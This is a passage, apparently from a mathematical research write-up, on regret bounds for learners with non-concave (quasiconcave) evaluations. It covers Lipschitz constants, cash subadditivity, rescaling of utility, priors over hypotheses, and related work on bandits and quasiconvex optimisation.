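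In such a class, the loss can actually occur. Let g be steepest at 1/2, with g(t) = 1/2 + √((t − 1/2)/2) above 1/2 and the mirror image below. Suppose two arms win with probabilities 1/2 + ε/2 and 1/2 − ε/2, where ε = 1/√T, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The difference is too small to detect reliably in T rounds, so any learner plays the worse arm for at least a fixed share of the rounds under one of the two hypotheses. For 10,000 rounds, ε is 0.01 and the better arm is worth 0.505. A learner that divides its rounds equally has a regret of 50 on the original scale. On the new scale, the best value is 0.55 and the learner's is 0.5, so its regret is 500. With 100 million rounds, the two regrets are 5,000 and 500,000. Regret has grown by a factor of 100 on the original scale, in line with √T, and by a factor of 1,000 on the new scale, in line with T^(3/4).

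Learnability is more robust to rescaling. A continuous function g on a closed, bounded range is uniformly continuous, so ω(r) goes to zero as r does. So if average regret vanishes on one scale, it vanishes on every continuous rescaling. When g is strictly increasing, its inverse is also continuous, so the converse holds. Whether an agent without a utility scale can learn a class of hypotheses therefore doesn't depend on which of these scales it uses. But g must be continuous. If g jumps by 0.2 at the value of the best policy, a learner that approaches this value from below without reaching it always has a regret of at least 0.2.

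*Power-law learnability*, the property that Appel and Kosoy characterise, lies between the two. It requires regret of order T^c for some c below 1. If ω(r) is at most a constant times r^a, with a between 0 and 1, the rescaling may slow learning but preserves the power law, because the exponent c becomes 1 − a(1 − c), which is still below 1. The logarithmic rescaling gives a regret bound of order T/log T, which eventually exceeds T^c for every c below 1. The two arms above have regret of order √T on the original scale, but if the steep point of the logarithmic rescaling is moved to 1/2, no learner achieves a power law for them on the new scale, so the failure is not just a weakness of the bound.

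Appel and Kosoy test for power-law learnability by checking whether the decision-estimation coefficient shrinks like a power of the tolerance ε. The result depends on the units of reward because the coefficient bounds a difference in reward, although the Hellinger distance in the constraint involves only probabilities. For agents who satisfy Risk Independence, it is enough to measure reward in utility units, because the only rescaling still allowed replaces u by au + b, which leaves every exponent unchanged. For other agents, a claim about power-law learnability must either specify the scale or use a measure of regret that no rescaling of the evaluation can change, such as the sure bonus that would make up for the learner's shortfall.

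## Lipschitz bounds without concavity

Certainty equivalents fix the units of regret, but a regret proof must also bound how much errors in estimated payoffs can change the value. With a Lipschitz constant L, changing every payoff by at most d changes the value by at most L·d. Many infra-Bayesian proofs assume both concavity and a finite L, but neither property implies the other.

### Adding a sure amount

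An evaluation is *cash subadditive* if adding a sure amount k ≥ 0 to every payoff raises the value by at most k. Translation invariance requires the rise to be exactly k. Since evaluations never fall when a payoff rises, cash subadditivity is equivalent to having a Lipschitz constant of 1.

One direction is immediate, because adding k changes every payoff by k. For the other direction, suppose that profiles φ and ψ differ by at most d in every state. Then φ is nowhere higher than ψ + d, so

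I(φ) ≤ I(ψ + d) ≤ I(ψ) + d,

by monotonicity and then cash subadditivity. Swapping φ and ψ gives the opposite bound. If payoffs can't exceed 1, ψ + d may be out of range. For profiles strictly inside the range, one can divide the line from φ to ψ into steps so short that every shift stays inside, and add up the bounds. Continuity extends the result to the edges. The same proof works for any L, with "at most L·k" in place of "at most k".

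To find the Lipschitz constant, it is therefore enough to raise all payoffs by the same amount. If the evaluation is differentiable, its value then rises at a rate equal to the sum of its partial derivatives. In the running example, (x + y)/(2 + |x − y|), this sum is 2/(2 + |x − y|), which is at most 1. So the example has a Lipschitz constant of 1 although it isn't concave.

The evaluation √(xy), by contrast, is concave but has no finite Lipschitz constant. It is normalised, because √(k·k) = k, and concave, because it is the lower envelope of the linear functions (ax + y/a)/2 over all a > 0. The profile (1, 0) is worth 0, and raising the second payoff by 0.01 raises the value by 0.1, ten times the change in the payoff. Raising it by only 0.0001 raises the value by 0.01, a hundred times the change, and this ratio grows without bound as the change shrinks.

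The table gives an example of each combination. All four evaluations are normalised and quasiconcave.

| | Lipschitz constant of 1 | No finite Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| Concave | Lowest expected payoff when state 1 has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 | √(xy) |
| Not concave | The running example | The lower of √(xy) and the running example |

The last entry is quasiconcave because the set of profiles with value at least t is the intersection of two convex sets, one for each evaluation. It isn't concave, because its value is 0.5 at (1/2, 1/2) and 0.4 at (3/4, 1/4), but 0.444 at their midpoint, which is below the average of 0.45. Near (1, 0) it equals √(xy), so it is infinitely steep there.

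A concave evaluation with values between 0 and 1 can be very steep only where some payoff is close to zero. If every payoff is at least r, lowering them all by r reduces the value by at most 1. The average slope over that stretch is therefore at most 1/r, and a concave function can't get steeper further up. For example, √(xy) has a Lipschitz constant of about 5 when every payoff is at least 0.01.

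Quasiconcave evaluations lack this protection. For example, suppose a smooth decision maker gives equal weight to two candidate distributions, each of which assigns probability 1 to a different state, and has a function v that is 20 times as steep below 1/2 as above it. At the profile (0.49, 1), adding a small sure amount raises the certainty equivalent by 10.5 times that amount, whereas a concave evaluation would raise it by at most about 2 times.

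The constant can also depend on the hypothesis. Suppose the square-root bettor from the first section thinks that the share of red balls is either ε or 1 − ε, with equal probability. The Lipschitz constant is then 1/2 + 1/(4√(ε(1 − ε))), which is about 1.05 for ε = 0.3 and about 3 for ε = 0.01. Each constant is finite, but a uniform regret bound needs a single constant that holds for every hypothesis in the class, and none exists if the class includes arbitrarily small ε.

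### Interest rates and default

Cash subadditivity comes from the theory of financial reserves. El Karoui and Ravanelli (2007), in *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity*, point out that a regulator sets a reserve today to cover a position that pays out later. Translation invariance treats money today and money later as the same unit, which is unreasonable if nobody knows the right discount factor. Cash subadditivity requires only that an extra unit later be worth at most one unit now, which is true if the discount factor never exceeds 1.

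Suppose the regulator knows only that the discount factor is between 0.9 and 1. The worst case is 0.9 for gains and 1 for losses, so a fair coin toss between gaining and losing 100 is worth (90 − 100)/2 = −5 today. Adding a sure 10 changes the outcomes to a gain of 110 and a loss of 90, which raises the value by 9.5 to (99 − 90)/2 = 4.5.

El Karoui and Ravanelli keep the concavity assumption (convexity, in terms of risk). They show that such an evaluation is a worst case, with penalties, over measures whose total mass is at most 1. The missing mass can represent the chance that the other party defaults and pays nothing. To prove this, they add a default state with its own payoff z and define

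Î(φ, z) = I(φ − z) + z.

This new evaluation is translation invariant because adding k to both φ and z leaves φ − z unchanged. Cash subadditivity is exactly the condition that keeps the evaluation from falling when z rises.

The same construction does not bring the running example into the concave class. The extra state restores translation invariance, but Î is not quasiconcave, so the taste for hedging is lost. If Î were quasiconcave, it would also be concave, because it is translation invariant. Setting z to 0 would then make I concave, which it isn't. For instance, with the default payoff listed last, (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (7/6, 1/6, 1/6) are both worth 0.5 under Î, but their midpoint is worth only about 0.483.

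*Intrinsic risk measures* (2016) notes that convexity and quasiconvexity are equivalent under translation invariance but not under cash subadditivity. According to *Quasi-Logconvex Measures of Risk* (2022), Cerreia-Vioglio and three co-authors concluded in 2011 that anyone who replaces translation invariance with cash subadditivity should also replace convexity with quasiconvexity.

Cash subadditivity doesn't even require quasiconcavity, which represents a preference for hedging. For example, the maximum of two payoffs has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it equals 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1) and only 1/2 at their midpoint. In *Cash-subadditive risk measures without quasi-convexity*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) prove a result that can be restated for evaluations: every cash-subadditive evaluation is the upper envelope of a family of quasiconcave, cash-subadditive ones.

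Cash subadditivity can fail when the reserve itself is at risk. *Beyond cash-additive risk measures* (2012) considers reserves held in a bond that may default. If the bond can default only on its interest, each unit invested returns at least one unit, so a sure unit later never replaces more than one unit of reserve, and cash subadditivity always holds. If the bond may also lose principal, a sure unit later can be worth more than a unit of reserve, which corresponds to a Lipschitz constant above 1.

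### From estimation error to regret

The following simplified set-up, which doesn't come from the literature, isolates what the Lipschitz constant does in a regret proof. Each of K arms has a fixed payoff profile, and each pull gives the learner a noisy reading of the arm's payoff in every state. The regret in a round is the value of the best arm's profile minus the value of the chosen arm's profile.

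After n pulls of an arm, the average readings are typically within about 1/√n of the true payoffs, so the estimated value is within about L/√n of the true value. The learner follows UCB, scoring each arm by its estimated value plus this margin. As long as the estimates stay within their margins, the highest score is at least the value of the best arm, so the round's regret is at most twice the chosen arm's margin. The total regret over T rounds is therefore at most about 4L√(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. Lemma 6 in Kosoy and Pathak's proof similarly converts a distance into a loss of reward.

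This proof never mixes two profiles, so it requires neither concavity nor quasiconcavity, but it does require the value to change slowly with the payoffs. For √(xy), changing the payoffs by up to d can change the value by √d, so the margin is n^(−1/4) and the regret bound is of order T^(3/4).

With some kinds of noise, no learner can improve on this rate. Suppose the readings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, however small the payoff. Arm 1 has the profile (1, 0) or (1, 0.01), so it is worth either 0 or 0.1, and arm 2 gives 0.05 for certain. Even 10,000 readings determine the unknown payoff only to within a standard error of 0.01, so the learner can't reliably tell which arm is better. More generally, let the unknown payoff be 0 or 1/√T, and let arm 2 give half of T^(−1/4). A standard two-hypothesis argument then shows that the regret is at least T^(3/4)/8 in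 one of the two cases. This bound grows from 125 for 10,000 rounds to 125,000 for 100 million, while √T grows only from 100 to 10,000.

With other kinds of noise, √(xy) causes no such trouble. If every reading is itself a payoff between 0 and 1, readings with mean y have variance at most y, so the average of n readings is off by about √(y/n). The slope of √y is 1/(2√y), so the error in √y is about 1/(2√n). This approximation fails when y is below 1/n, but the error is still of order 1/√n. The regret is therefore of order √T again. A finite Lipschitz constant is sufficient for the usual rate in this set-up, but not necessary.

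The Lipschitz constant L also limits how much value an agent can lose by ignoring the distant future. If payoffs are discounted averages of rewards between 0 and 1, rewards after round n change them by at most γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor, and so change the value by at most L·γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, an agent with L = 1 can ignore everything after round 459 and lose at most 0.01 in value. With L = 3, it has to look 568 rounds ahead for the same guarantee. An agent that applies √(xy) to such payoffs may have to look 917 rounds ahead, because a payoff error of 0.0001 can cause a value error of 0.01.

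### The constant in infra-Bayesian theory

If payoffs may be any real numbers, an infradistribution's Lipschitz constant is the smallest upper bound on the total mass of the measures that matter in its set form. When a measure's total mass is below 1, the missing mass can naturally be read as the probability that the process never starts, as in El Karoui and Ravanelli. The meaning of a total mass above 1 is less clear.

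The linear functions whose infimum is √(xy) put weights of a/2 and 1/(2a) on the two states, so their total mass, (a + 1/a)/2, is unbounded. The function √(xy) is still an infradistribution under the definition in the first section, which only requires uniform continuity. A later version of the theory excludes such evaluations because it requires a finite Lipschitz constant. One advantage of the weaker condition is that uniform limits preserve it, whereas a uniform limit of Lipschitz functions may not be Lipschitz.

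The Lipschitz constant matters most when an agent combines infinitely many hypotheses. If hypothesis i has prior weight ζᵢ and Lipschitz constant Lᵢ, the weighted average of their values has a Lipschitz constant of at most Σζᵢ·Lᵢ, provided this sum is finite. For example, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, the sum is 2 if the constants are 1, 2, 3, … but infinite if they are 2, 4, 8, ….

In the second case, the average can be infinitely steep. Suppose hypothesis i values a sure payoff x at 2ⁱ·x or 1, whichever is lower. With the weights above, the average value of a sure payoff of 1/1,024 is 11/1,024, or 11 times the payoff. For a payoff of about one in a million (2^(−20)), the factor is 21, and it keeps growing as the payoff shrinks. The bound Σζᵢ·Lᵢ doesn't depend on concavity, since it only adds up changes in value.

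Taking the worst case over infinitely many hypotheses requires the stronger condition that a single upper bound holds for all the Lipschitz constants. A rule that assigns an infradistribution to each situation an agent might face also needs a shared bound. Constants above 1 can also multiply from one step to the next.

### Bandits with general risk criteria

Researchers have proved regret bounds for many criteria that aren't concave. In *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria*, Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi (2018) study arms with fixed but unknown reward distributions. A function U scores the distribution of all the rewards the learner receives during the game. U could be the average reward, the average of the worst 5% of rewards, or the *Sharpe ratio*, which subtracts a target from the average reward and divides the result by a measure of spread.

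Under their main continuity condition, moving a distribution by a distance d changes U by at most b(d + d^q), for some constants b > 0 and q ≥ 1. For small d this is a Lipschitz condition, so it excludes a criterion whose value changes in proportion to √d. The choice of distance depends on the criterion, and the observed distribution of each arm's rewards has to approach the true one quickly enough in that distance.

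The theorems also assume that U is quasiconvex in the distribution, so a mixture of two distributions scores no better than the better of the two. This is compatible with a taste for hedging because hedging averages the payoffs within each state, whereas mixing distributions means choosing at random which arm to play. For example, the average of the worst 5% of rewards is concave in the payoffs and convex in the distribution. The theorems cover the Sharpe ratio too, although it is quasiconvex but not convex in the distribution.

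The algorithm, U-UCB, adds a margin to the score of each arm's observed rewards, as in the set-up above. Cassel and colleagues divide regret by T, so their bound on total regret is of order K√(T·log(KT)) when one arm is strictly best. If U is also smooth, meaning nearly linear over short distances, the bound improves to K²·log(KT).

Quasiconvexity makes it asymptotically optimal to play a single arm, so the proof has a simple benchmark and can split the regret by arm. An ambiguity-averse agent may do better by alternating between arms, for example between red and black tickets on an urn whose mix never changes. Cassel and colleagues say that most of their proof techniques also work without quasiconvexity, but they don't develop that case. Their criteria also depend only on reward distributions that the agent can eventually learn from the data. The theorems therefore support the step from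 estimation error to value error outside the concave class, but not a regret bound against an adversary who can keep changing the odds.

Even a criterion as familiar as a percentile can fail the continuity condition. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 0 with probability close to 5% and a reward of 1 otherwise. The 5th percentile of its rewards is 0 if that probability is at least 5%, and 1 if it is lower. To bound the regret for percentiles, Cassel and colleagues require that the cumulative distribution not be too flat where it crosses the chosen level. In their simulations with distributions that violate this or related conditions, the score of the observed rewards approached its limit more slowly than (log T)/T.

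*Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits* (2026) uses Lipschitz conditions in a similar way for learners who distort the probabilities of gains and losses, for example by exaggerating small probabilities. Raising an arm's mean reward by k, with the noise unchanged, raises its distorted value by at most 2k. This is the cash-subadditivity inequality with 2k in place of k. The inequality holds for every increasing distortion, including discontinuous ones, and the factor of 2 also appears in the regret bound. If the learner also applies separate utility functions to gains and losses, the sum of those functions' Lipschitz constants replaces the 2.

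*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) instead measures distance by the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average over the worst 5% of outcomes has a Lipschitz constant of 20, and the average over the worst 1% has one of 100. Both criteria are translation invariant, so their constant is 1 when distance is measured by changes in the payoffs themselves. The L in a regret bound therefore has to be based on the same distance as the learner's estimation error.

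Concavity matters when a learner improves its choices by following a slope. *Concave Statistical Utility Maximization Bandits via Influence-Function Gradients* (2026) assumes that utility is concave in the share of rounds given to each arm, and its algorithm repeatedly shifts these shares in the direction in which utility seems to rise fastest. For a concave function, the slope at the current shares limits how much the learner could still gain. The cube of the lower of two payoffs is quasiconcave and has a Lipschitz constant of 3, but its slope gives no such limit. After a fraction s of the distance from (1, 0) to (1/2, 1/2), its value is s³/8. The slope at the start is zero although the full move gains 1/8, so the slope does not direct the learner away from (1, 0).

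## Averaging over rounds and over hypotheses

A Lipschitz bound limits how much errors in the payoffs can change a value. Regret proofs also average over the rounds of a game and over the hypotheses in a prior, and concavity matters most in these averaging steps. The arguments below follow from the definitions and do not come from the literature, except where a source is cited.

### From single rounds to the whole game

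Suppose the learner takes one option per round and a single draw at the end settles all of them, as if it bought a ticket on urn B every day and someone drew one ball on the last day. What it holds at the end, per round, is the average of the payoff profiles it chose. If I is concave, then

I(average profile) ≥ average of the values I(φ_t),

where φ_t is the profile chosen in round t. A bound on the average shortfall per round is therefore also a bound on the shortfall of the whole game.

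If I is only quasiconcave, this guarantees only that the average profile is worth at least as much as the worst round. In the running example, the midpoint of (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 0) is worth 0.4, less than their average value of 0.417. If a learner divides 1,000 rounds equally between these two profiles, its shortfalls from the best value of 0.5 in each round total about 83, but the shortfall of the average profile, multiplied by 1,000 rounds, is 100.

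The worst-round guarantee is also of little use to a learner that explores. One exploratory round with the profile (0, 0) lowers the guarantee to zero, even if the other 999,999 rounds are perfect.

### How much the average can lose

For the running example, the loss is small. Its value is a fraction with numerator x + y and denominator D = 2 + |x − y|. Averaging profiles averages the numerators, and the denominator of the average profile is at most the average of the denominators. So

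I(average profile) ≥ (sum of D_t·I(φ_t)) / (sum of D_t).

This is a weighted average of the round values, with weights D_t between 2 and 3, so the regret of the average profile is at most 3/2 times the average regret of the rounds. If the total regret of the rounds is of order √T, so is that of the whole game.

Pedramfar, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Tilted Convexity and an Exact Offline-Online Separation*, study conditions of this kind in general. One of them, restated for evaluations, concerns two profiles with values a ≥ b and weights λ and 1 − λ. It requires their mixture to be worth at least

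(γλa + (1 − λ)b) / (γλ + 1 − λ),

where γ is between 0 and 1. The formula is an ordinary average in which the better profile counts for less. At γ = 1 it is the inequality for concave evaluations, and at γ = 0 it is the one for quasiconcave evaluations. The weights above show that the running example satisfies it with γ = 2/3. No larger γ works, because at 2/3 the formula gives exactly 0.4 for the even mixture of (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 0).

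Other quasiconcave evaluations satisfy the condition for no positive γ. Consider

I(x, y) = max( min(x, y), min((x + y)/2, 0.49) ).

This agent uses even odds for values up to 0.49 and assumes the worst above that. The evaluation is normalised and quasiconcave, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. It values (1/2, 1/2) at 0.5 and (1, 0) at 0.49. A learner that takes (1, 0) in 2% of rounds and (1/2, 1/2) in the rest has an average round regret of 0.0002. But its average profile is (0.51, 0.49), which is worth 0.49, so the regret of the whole game is 0.01 per round, fifty times the average round regret.

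A finite Lipschitz constant L still limits the damage. Let r be the average round regret, with payoffs between 0 and 1, and pick a threshold ε. At most a share r/ε of the rounds can have a regret above ε. By quasiconcavity, the average profile of the remaining rounds has a regret of at most ε. Putting the bad rounds back changes each average payoff by at most r/ε, and so changes the value by at most L·r/ε. The total is smallest at ε = √(L·r), which gives

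regret of the average profile ≤ 2√(L·r).

So if the average round regret vanishes, the regret of the whole game vanishes too, and learnability survives without concavity. The rate may not. A total round regret of √T becomes a bound of order T^(3/4). Replacing 0.49 by 1/2 − δ shows that no general conversion does better than a square root, since a learner that takes (1, 0) in a share 2δ of the rounds has an average round regret of 2δ² and a whole-game regret of δ. (Measuring each round's shortfall by the sure bonus that would make up for it avoids this loss.)

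### Mixtures as comparators

In the running example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are worth 1/3 each, but their even mixture is worth 1/2. A learner that alternates between them averages (1/2, 1/2), so its regret against the best single arm is −1/6 per round. This comparator is too lenient, because a learner could play one arm forever and have no regret while missing a third of the value it could have had.

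The natural comparator is the best mixture of arms, but using it changes which values a proof has to sum. Every arm the alternating learner plays is worth 1/3, which is 1/6 less than the comparator, although the learner's average profile is worth as much as the comparator. The proof therefore has to score the mixture the learner aims for in each round, not the arm it plays. The same is true for concave evaluations, since the maximin bettor also values the even mixture of tickets on urn B above either ticket.

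Finding the best mixture is not hard if the profiles are known. In the running example, a mixture is worth at least t if and only if it satisfies two linear inequalities, so a linear program can check whether any mixture of the arms reaches t. We can then approximate the best value by repeating the check, raising t if some mixture reaches it and lowering t if none does.

### When randomising counts as hedging

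In the economists' framework, tossing a coin to choose a ticket is by definition another way to get the even mixture, because a mixture of acts gives, in each state, a lottery over what the acts give in that state. The odds of the lottery are known and must be the same in every state.

Infra-Bayesian theory doesn't assume this. Its policies are deterministic. An agent that wants to randomise chooses a distribution as its action, then receives the random number generator's output as part of its observation. The generator is therefore part of the environment, which may bias it or react to it, and the hypothesis has to describe how. For the maximin bettor, the hypothesis about the coin determines the value of the toss.

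| Hypothesis about the coin and urn B (30 to 70 red balls) | Value of tossing for the colour |
|---|---|
| The coin is fair and the mix of balls does not depend on it | 0.50 |
| The chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the mix does not depend on the toss | 0.46 |
| The coin is fair, but the mix may depend on the toss | 0.30 |

In the middle row, the worst case occurs when the coin picks red with probability 0.6 and only 30 balls are red, which gives a winning probability of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46. The other two rows are the familiar cases where the supplier sets the mix before the toss and after it. Similarly, alternating between the tickets without a coin hedges only if the supplier can't change the mix between rounds.

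### A prior over hypotheses

A learner that doesn't know which hypothesis is true can give each one a prior weight and choose the policy with the highest weighted average value. A theorem in infra-Bayesian theory supports this approach for crisp hypotheses, and its proof works almost unchanged for other evaluations.

Let the hypotheses be h₁, h₂, …, with positive prior weights ζ₁, ζ₂, … that sum to 1. Let I_i(π) be the value of policy π under h_i, between 0 and 1, and let r_i(π) be its whole-policy regret. Both may depend on the discount factor γ. Suppose the class is learnable, meaning that some family of policies π_γ has r_i(π_γ) → 0 for every i as γ approaches 1. The theorem is that policies maximising the prior average Σζ_i·I_i also learn the class.

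1. The average regret Σζ_i·r_i(π_γ) goes to zero. For any ε, choose N so that all hypotheses after the first N have a total weight below ε/2. Their regrets are at most 1, so they add less than ε/2. For γ close enough to 1, each of the first N regrets is below ε/2, so together they also add less than ε/2.
2. The average regret of a policy equals Σζ_i·(best value under h_i), which doesn't depend on the policy, minus the policy's average value. The policy with the highest average value therefore has the lowest average regret, which is below ε too.
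3. No regret is negative, so a single term can't exceed the sum. Under h_i, the regret of the prior-optimal policy is less than ε/ζ_i. For any fixed i, this goes to zero with ε.

The last step also bounds the regret under each hypothesis before we take the limit. If the average regret is 0.001, the regret under a hypothesis with prior weight 0.01 is at most 0.1. A prior that favours simple hypotheses thus allows more regret under complicated ones, which are usually harder to learn.

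The proof never mixes two profiles or two policies, so it needs neither concavity nor quasiconcavity. It doesn't need an exactly optimal policy either. One exists for crisp hypotheses, because the policies form a compact set and values depend on them continuously. In other cases, a policy within η of the supremum of the average values is enough, as long as η goes to zero. This adds η/ζ_i to the bound.

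The proof needs values that are bounded and can be added across hypotheses. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … and the values under h_i range from 0 to 2^i. Then each hypothesis that the learner has not yet learned to perform well under can contribute as much as 1 to the average regret. Since infinitely many such hypotheses can remain at every stage, the average can stay infinite even though the regret under each hypothesis tends to zero. Ranges R_i that grow with i are fine as long as Σζ_i·R_i is finite.

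The common scale determines which policy the agent adopts. Multiplying one hypothesis's values by 10 has the same effect on the choice as multiplying its prior weight by 10. Continuous rescalings don't affect learnability, so any bounded continuous choice of scales leads to a policy that learns the class in the long run. But the policies differ, and so do their regrets at any given stage. Using certainty equivalents in a shared utility function fixes the scale.

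### The average may punish hedging

If every I_i is concave, their average under the prior is also concave, and an infra-Bayesian agent that averages infradistributions under its prior gets another infradistribution. An average of quasiconcave evaluations need not be quasiconcave.

Take two equally weighted hypotheses, each of which applies the running example to a different pair of states. Policy A gives (1/2, 1/2) under the first hypothesis and (1, 0) under the second. Policy B gives (1, 0) under the first and (1/2, 1/2) under the second. Both have an average value of 0.417. A fair, independent coin toss between them gives (3/4, 1/4) under either hypothesis, which is worth 0.4. An agent that uses either hypothesis alone never objects to hedging, but an agent that averages the two prefers either policy to the coin toss.

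Exchanging the roles of A and B proves a more general result. If the sum of two equal copies of I is quasiconcave, then swapping any two profiles φ and ψ between the copies shows that 2·I((φ + ψ)/2) is at least I(φ) + I(ψ). If I is also continuous, it is therefore concave.

Gérard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans proved in 1982 that if a quasiconcave function is a sum of non-constant terms, each depending on its own separate group of variables, then all but at most one of the terms are concave. *On Debreu-Koopmans Theorem for Additively Decomposed Quasiconvex Functions with Applications* (Lara, 2026) describes the dilemma this creates for economists, who like to model preferences as sums and also want them to favour diversification.

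The sum ln(1 + y) − ln(2 − x), for x and y between 0 and 1, is an example of the exception. It is quasiconcave because it is at least c exactly when 1 + y ≥ e^c·(2 − x), which is a linear condition on x and y. Its second term is convex in x, not concave, but the first term is concave enough in y to offset this.

When certainty equivalents are averaged over hypotheses, a single non-concave evaluation stops the average from being quasiconcave, even if all the others are ordinary expectations. Suppose I₁ is continuous but not concave, and I₂ is any normalised evaluation on other states. On sure payoffs, I₂ equals the payoff, so it is linear there and cannot offset I₁'s lack of concavity. For example, with equal weights, (1/2, 1/2) with a sure 0.3 and (1, 0) with a sure 0.467 both have an average value of 0.4, but their midpoint, (3/4, 1/4) with a sure 0.383, has an average value of only 0.392.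 Other weights only change the sure payoffs needed, and choosing two profiles close together keeps those payoffs in range.

Lara asks what remains of quasiconvexity in a sum. For quasiconcave functions, the answer is that moving in a straight line towards a point where every term is highest never lowers the sum. A learner usually has no such point, because the best policy under one hypothesis is not the best under another. In a learnable class, however, some policy π is nearly the best under every hypothesis that carries much weight. If we mix π with any policy ρ, using a coin that counts as a hedge, quasiconcavity makes the mixture worth at least the lower of the two policies' values under each h_i. Since π's value is at least ρ's minus r_i(π), the mixture is on average worth at least as much as ρ, minus the average regret of π. Mixing with a policy that learns therefore loses almost no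 value in the long run, unlike the coin toss between A and B, neither of which learns.

### Taking the worst hypothesis instead

An agent could also judge each policy by its lowest value over all hypotheses. This preserves quasiconcavity, because if two policies are worth at least t under every hypothesis, so is their mixture. It also uses only the order of the values, so the agent has to know whether 0.4 under one hypothesis is better than 0.3 under another, but not by how much. Cubing all the values would change none of its choices.

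A single hypothesis h₀ under which every policy is worth 0 can stop all learning. Every policy then has a lowest value of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one that explores. Under a prior average, h₀ adds the same amount to every policy and does not affect the comparison. A hypothesis with a low but positive best value can also do harm. If the best value under h₀ is 0.2, the agent is content with 0.2 under every hypothesis, even one where it could have had 0.9.

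A third rule picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Every policy has zero regret under a hopeless hypothesis, so the rule ignores such hypotheses. It also preserves the preference for hedging, because subtracting a constant from each I_i and then taking the minimum preserves quasiconcavity. The three rules rank the policies above as follows.

| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Coin toss | Preferred |
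|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average value | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.400 | A or B |
| Highest lowest value | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Coin toss |
| Smallest largest regret | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.100 | Coin toss |

With infinitely many hypotheses, the third rule can fail to learn a learnable class. Suppose arm 1 always pays 1/2. Under hypothesis n, arm 2 pays nothing for its first n pulls and 1 on every later pull, and under one further hypothesis it never pays. A learner that tries arm 2 about √T times before giving up learns every one of these hypotheses. But for any T, there is a hypothesis under which arm 2 would have started paying just after the learner gave up, so the learner's worst-case regret per round stays close to 1/2. Among policies that don't randomise, the lowest worst-case regret per round is about 1/4, and trying arm 2 for half of the game achieves it. If arm 2 never pays, that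 policy loses 1/4 per round however long the game lasts.

Prior weights repair this if the agent minimises the largest value of ζ_i·r_i(π). For a family that learns the class, this quantity goes to zero, because late hypotheses have tiny weights and the regrets under early ones go to zero. The minimising policy does at least as well, so its regret under h_i is at most that quantity divided by ζ_i, which also goes to zero. The rule therefore learns every learnable countable class, as the prior average does, and it preserves quasiconcavity. It still requires differences in value to be comparable across hypotheses. Because regret depends on the best available policy, adding a policy that the agent would never choose can change its choice among the others.

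### Optimising quasiconvex losses

Research on optimisation ran into the same problem with sums. It usually works with losses, so quasiconvex functions take the place of quasiconcave ones.

*Beyond Convexity* (Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) studies *normalised gradient descent*, a method due to Yurii Nesterov that takes steps of fixed length in the direction of steepest descent. Suppose the loss changes by at most G per unit of distance near its minimum x*, and the loss at the current point x is more than ε above the minimum. Then every point within ε/G of x* has a lower loss than x. For a quasiconvex loss, the gradient at x can't point towards any point with a lower loss, so this whole ball around x* lies on the downhill side of x. A step of length ε/G therefore lowers the squared distance to x* by at least (ε/G)². Starting at distance R, the method gets within ε of the minimum after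 at most R²G²/ε² steps, or 10,000 steps if R = G = 1 and ε = 0.01.

The direction of the slope is ordinal information, since no smooth rescaling with a positive derivative changes it. But the method needs a nonzero slope, so it would get stuck at (1, 0) in the earlier example of the cubed lower payoff.

Normalised gradient descent, which uses only the gradient's direction, can fail when the loss is an average of many losses. Hazan and colleagues give an example in which each sampled loss is convex. With ε = 0.1, nine samples in ten have a slope of −0.05 and one in ten has a slope of 0.95, so the average slope is 0.05 and the learner should move left. If it averages two samples per step, there is an 81% chance that both have the gentle slope, in which case it takes a full step to the right. The chance that it ever gets within ε of the minimum is less than 1 in 260,000. Ordinary gradient descent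 would take small steps on the gentle slopes and a large one on the steep slope, so on average it would move left. The normalised method works if it averages enough samples per step, of order 1/ε², and if those averages satisfy a local form of quasiconvexity.

That second condition is a real restriction. One of their examples adds two S-shaped curves, 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and 1/(1 + e^(−y)). The points (ln 16, −ln 4) and (−ln 4, ln 16) both have a loss of about 1.14, but their midpoint has a loss of about 1.33. They also cite a 1996 result that the number of local minima of such sums can grow exponentially with the dimension.

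Later work changed the benchmark, strengthened the condition on the losses, or did both. Lara and Vega (2024), in *Delayed Feedback in Online Non-Convex Optimization*, did both. They compare the learner with the best decision for each separate round, partly because the sum of two strongly quasiconvex losses may have several minimisers even though each has only one. Their losses are *quasar-convex*, which means that the slope towards the minimiser, multiplied by the distance to it and by a fixed factor, is at least as large as the excess loss. Quasiconvexity alone does not link the slope to the excess loss in this way. Their regret bound is of order d·√(T·P), where d is the longest delay before the learner sees a loss and P is the total distance that the minimiser moves from round to round. If the minimiser keeps jumping back and forth, P grows in proportion to T and the bound no longer guarantees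 that average regret shrinks.

Pedramfar and colleagues found exactly how well a polynomial-time learner can do against the best fixed point over all rounds. In each of T rounds, the learner picks a point and then sees that round's reward function, which is nonnegative and belongs to one of their classes with parameter γ. A polynomial-time learner can earn at least γ times the best fixed point's total reward, minus an amount of order √T. For any larger share, no polynomial-time learner can keep the shortfall sublinear unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. Each reward function is easy to maximise alone, but their sum can be hard to maximise because adding enough members of the class to one concave function can produce almost any smooth function.

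The limit is on computing time, not information. If the reward functions share a Lipschitz constant, a learner with unlimited time could lay a fine grid over the options and treat each grid point as an arm. The result still matters for the argument from a prior, because a prior average over hypotheses is also a sum of evaluations. That argument shows that a policy with nearly the highest average value learns the class, but when the evaluations are not concave, finding such a policy may be as hard as optimising an arbitrary smooth function. Evaluations must rise with every payoff, but the functions in Pedramfar and colleagues' proof need not, so the proof leaves open whether priors over evaluations are equally hard.

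## Measuring regret by compensation

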